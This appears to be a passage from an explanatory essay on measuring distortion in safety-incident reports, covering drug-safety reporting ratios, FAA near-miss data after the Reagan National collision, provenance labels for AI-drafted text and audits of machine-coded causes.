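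The model produces a list of sites to audit. It cannot show that any of them underreported, because nobody knew how many events each site should have reported. Barmaz and Ménard set no fixed cut-off and suggest alert levels such as 5% and 15%. Even if all 125 sites reported perfectly, around six could fall below the 5% level by chance, which is more than the four on the published list.

In *Artificial intelligence in healthcare*, a review of AI tools for patient safety, De Micco, Di Palma and colleagues (2025) credit the model with reducing the need for audits. Barmaz and Ménard expected that benefit but gave no before-and-after audit figures. In *An Open-Source R Package for Detection of Adverse Events Under-Reporting*, Koneswarakantha, Adyanthaya and colleagues (2024) present a free tool for the same job. In tests at three companies, it worked particularly well when the underreporting sites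 reported far less than the rest.

The model's biggest limitation is that it compares sites only with one another. If every site reported half of its events, μ would be half as large and no site would stand out. The method is also unusually easy to apply to trials, because the sponsor knows how many patients each site has and the sites treat similar patients in the same way. A hospital group could easily try it on similar wards, since it needs only reports and patient numbers. With ASRS, an analyst would first have to find out how many flights each group of pilots made.

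### Comparing proportions in drug-safety reports

Once a drug is on sale, regulators depend largely on voluntary reports from doctors, patients and manufacturers. These reports don't show how many people took the drug, so analysts compare proportions of reports instead. Suppose a database holds 500 reports about drug X, of which 20 mention liver injury, and 100,000 reports about all other drugs, of which 1,000 do. The proportional reporting ratio is

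(20 / 500) / (1,000 / 100,000) = 4% / 1% = 4

Analysts treat a high ratio as a reason to investigate, not as evidence that X makes liver injury four times as likely. Unlike a simple count, the ratio isn't inflated if doctors report every problem with X twice as readily because the drug is new. Both the 20 and the 500 double, and the ratio is still 4.

It offers no such protection if doctors become more likely to report one particular side effect, which often happens after publicity. Suppose X is no worse for the liver than other drugs, and 5 of its 500 reports mention liver injury, a ratio of 1. A news story then links X to liver injury, and doctors become four times as likely to report liver injury with X. The database now has 20 such reports out of 515, and the ratio rises to 3.9, which seems to confirm the story even though the story caused the extra reports.

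Publicity about one drug can also hide a problem with another. If a scandal over drug Y adds 3,000 reports of liver injury to the comparison group, liver injury's share of that group's reports rises from 1% to 3.9%. A drug with a ratio of 4 before the scandal would then have a ratio of about 1. Analysts can leave Y out of the comparison or use only reports from before the news, but either way they have fewer reports and must know which news affected reporting.

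More elaborate methods mainly address small numbers of reports. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) shares information between drugs to detect rare side effects and problems with newer drugs. In a test on statins, the method found more plausible signals than competing methods, though a plausible signal may still be false. It combines reports from all periods, so it cannot distinguish a steady problem from a surge after a news story.

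The same comparison could help with incident reports. If 6% of the reports from near Monterey mentioned poor radio reception, compared with 1% elsewhere, someone should probably check the transmitters. But a drafting tool that asked pilots near Monterey about their radios would distort the ratio just as a news story would.

### Counts that do not depend on reporting

A chart review is the most direct check on hospital reports, but nurses and physicians have to screen hundreds of charts. Software can do some of the screening. De Micco and colleagues list a 2020 project that searched clinical notes for severe incidents that staff had not reported, then presented the candidates in a reporting system. Such software will still miss harm that nobody wrote in the notes.

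In aviation, the data often already exist but are hard to access. Before the collision at Reagan National, PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, could not see the FAA's data on how close aircraft came to each other, according to Homendy. The Army did not take part in ASIAS, the data-sharing programme, and did not collect and combine safety data from its helicopters. ASIAS had access to some of the FAA's data on close encounters but did not actively monitor them. AIN's *FAA Progresses on NTSB Recs in Midair Investigation, but Much To Do* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, told senators in May 2026 that the agency had had enough data and that the problem was "a failure to translate that data into action".

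The NTSB has asked the FAA to write an objective definition of a "close proximity encounter" and to publish a database of such encounters and their locations. Homendy explained that without a standard measure, nobody can easily compare airports or follow one airport over time. The FAA does define a near midair collision, but the definition leaves room for judgement. Under the FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents*, an event counts if two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other and this creates a "possibility of collision", or if a pilot or other crew member reports a collision hazard. The choice of distance would matter a great deal, since the FAA's counts around Reagan National ranged from 5.6 to 390 a month depending on the distance used.

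In replies published in May 2026, the FAA often said only that it was reviewing or evaluating the NTSB's recommendations, according to The Air Current. It did say that it was creating new ways to share data on near midair collisions, which may or may not include a public database, and it promised updates on every recommendation by May 31, 2027. In September the NTSB rated 11 of the FAA's 33 replies "unacceptable". Airways' *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations* explains that this can mean the FAA disagreed, offered an inadequate alternative or took too long. The NTSB publicly singled out only one of the 11, about cockpit displays of nearby traffic, so it is unclear whether the board accepts the reply about the database.

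Congress could also intervene. The House passed the ALERT Act in 2026, and the text published by the U.S. Congress has two sections on close proximity encounters. House and Senate leaders announced an agreement in principle on civil aviation safety on November 17, but it is not yet law. The main provision that Walsh (2026) describes in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* is a requirement for equipment that lets pilots receive traffic information.

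The FAA used such counts in a case near Los Angeles. It had used AI tools to look for places where many helicopters and planes mix, and concentrated on Van Nuys and the neighbouring airport at Burbank. In 2025 it tried lowering the traffic pattern at Van Nuys by 200 feet. Collision-avoidance alerts for planes landing at Burbank fell, according to preliminary data that the FAA (2026) cites without giving figures, and it made the change permanent in January 2026. This is only a before-and-after comparison, and traffic may have changed in other ways. But cockpit equipment issues alerts whether or not a pilot writes a report, so a decline in reporting cannot explain the fall.

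A public database could provide a similar test of a larger change. At the end of March 2026, the FAA stopped letting helicopters and planes rely on sight to stay apart in much of the controlled airspace around airports. If the rule works, close passes should become rarer, but the number of pilot reports might not fall, because crews may be more likely to report a close pass once it is unusual.

Position data would not explain why two aircraft came close, so analysts would still need narratives. The NTSB therefore also wants the FAA to notify everyone involved in a close encounter soon enough to act on it. Helicopter crews who never knew they had caused alerts could then describe what they saw. Their extra reports would look like a sudden increase in danger unless analysts could check them against the database.

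### Keeping the original words

A feedback loop is much easier to undo if the agency still has what people wrote, so it should store the reporter's own text before a drafting tool suggests anything or a model shortens or summarises it. This takes little storage. At about 500 words each, all the reports ASRS received in June 2026 would take up less than 50 megabytes.

NASA destroys original reports to protect the confidentiality of the people who filed them, and fewer people might report if it kept the originals. As a compromise, NASA could remove names, places and other identifying details but keep the rest of the wording, including any mistakes. Analysts could then recode old reports if they found that a model had miscoded them.

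The evidence for keeping original reports comes mainly from experiments on model collapse, where retaining real data limited the damage. Keeping the originals does not recover facts that the reporter left out or make a defensive account less defensive.

### Labelling who wrote what

Provenance labels show which parts of a report came from a person and which from a model. One label for the whole report is not enough, because a nurse may write the narrative and a model may choose the cause. For the patient who received a blood thinner twice, a useful record might look like this:

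| Part of the report | Where it came from | Details to keep |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the two doses | The emergency nurse, without help | Date of writing |
| Sentence about the phone handover | The nurse, answering a drafting tool's question | The question and the tool's version |
| Cause: "communication" | A coding model | The model's version and its estimated probability of being right |
| Approval of the cause | An analyst | Whether the analyst saw the model's answer first |

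With these labels, a developer could train the next model only on causes that analysts had chosen independently. An investigator could also see that the handover was mentioned only because a tool prompted for it.

Software should create the labels. Curl's developers asked reporters whether they had used AI, and reporters soon stopped admitting it. Automatic labels take little effort to create but are easy to lose. OSHA's injury data, for example, no longer include the field that marked which occupation codes staff had reviewed.

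Labels can't identify text that someone pasted in from an outside chatbot, and they don't show which parts are correct. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' test, the machine's codes were better than the staff's, so a developer who discarded everything with a machine label could end up with worse data.

### Auditing a random sample

An agency can measure drift by having analysts code a random sample of reports without seeing the model's codes. For ambiguous reports like the one from Monterey, machine coding raised the share coded as human factors from 67% to 83%. If analysts coded 400 of these reports this way, they would assign human factors to about 67%, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points, which is small enough to clearly show the gap. At ten minutes a report, the audit would take about 67 hours.

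The agency can also use the sample to correct published totals. Suppose a model assigns a certain cause to 40% of all reports. In the sample, the model assigns that cause to 41% of reports and the analysts assign it to 33%. The agency can subtract the 8-point difference from 40% and publish an estimate of 32%.

The agency has to choose the reports at random so that the sample includes mistakes the model made with high confidence. A simple random sample catches few errors in rare categories, since a cause that occurs in 1% of reports would appear only about four times in a sample of 400. The agency could include more reports that might belong to rare categories, then weight each sampled report by the inverse of its chance of selection.

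The Bureau of Labor Statistics already holds back some cases to keep reassessing its software, which suggests that the method is practical on a large scale. But an audit compares the model only with people. If analysts and the model both tend to blame the pilot, the audit will not reveal the bias.

### Testing models against independent counts

Held-out reports have the same gaps as the rest of the corpus, so a count from another source would be a better test of advice about priorities. For example, a developer could ask a model which causes more harm in hospitals, fluid overload or falls with injury. In the 2012 inspection, fluid overload was more common, but staff had reported only the falls. A model that ranked falls first would match the reports but fail the test.

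Such tests are easy to run once a count exists, but few good counts do. Developers who used the same ones repeatedly would end up fitting their models to them, much as MIT's researchers improved their instructions on the same 10 incidents they used for scoring. Agencies could reduce this problem by keeping some counts private until a model is finished, or by testing its predictions against radar data from later months.

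A good score would show only that the model accurately estimates how often something happens, and only for the hazards, places and years that the count covers. Data such as radar tracks can't confirm that a crew misheard a clearance or that a nurse could not open another department's records, so people who can interview those involved still need to check the model's explanations.
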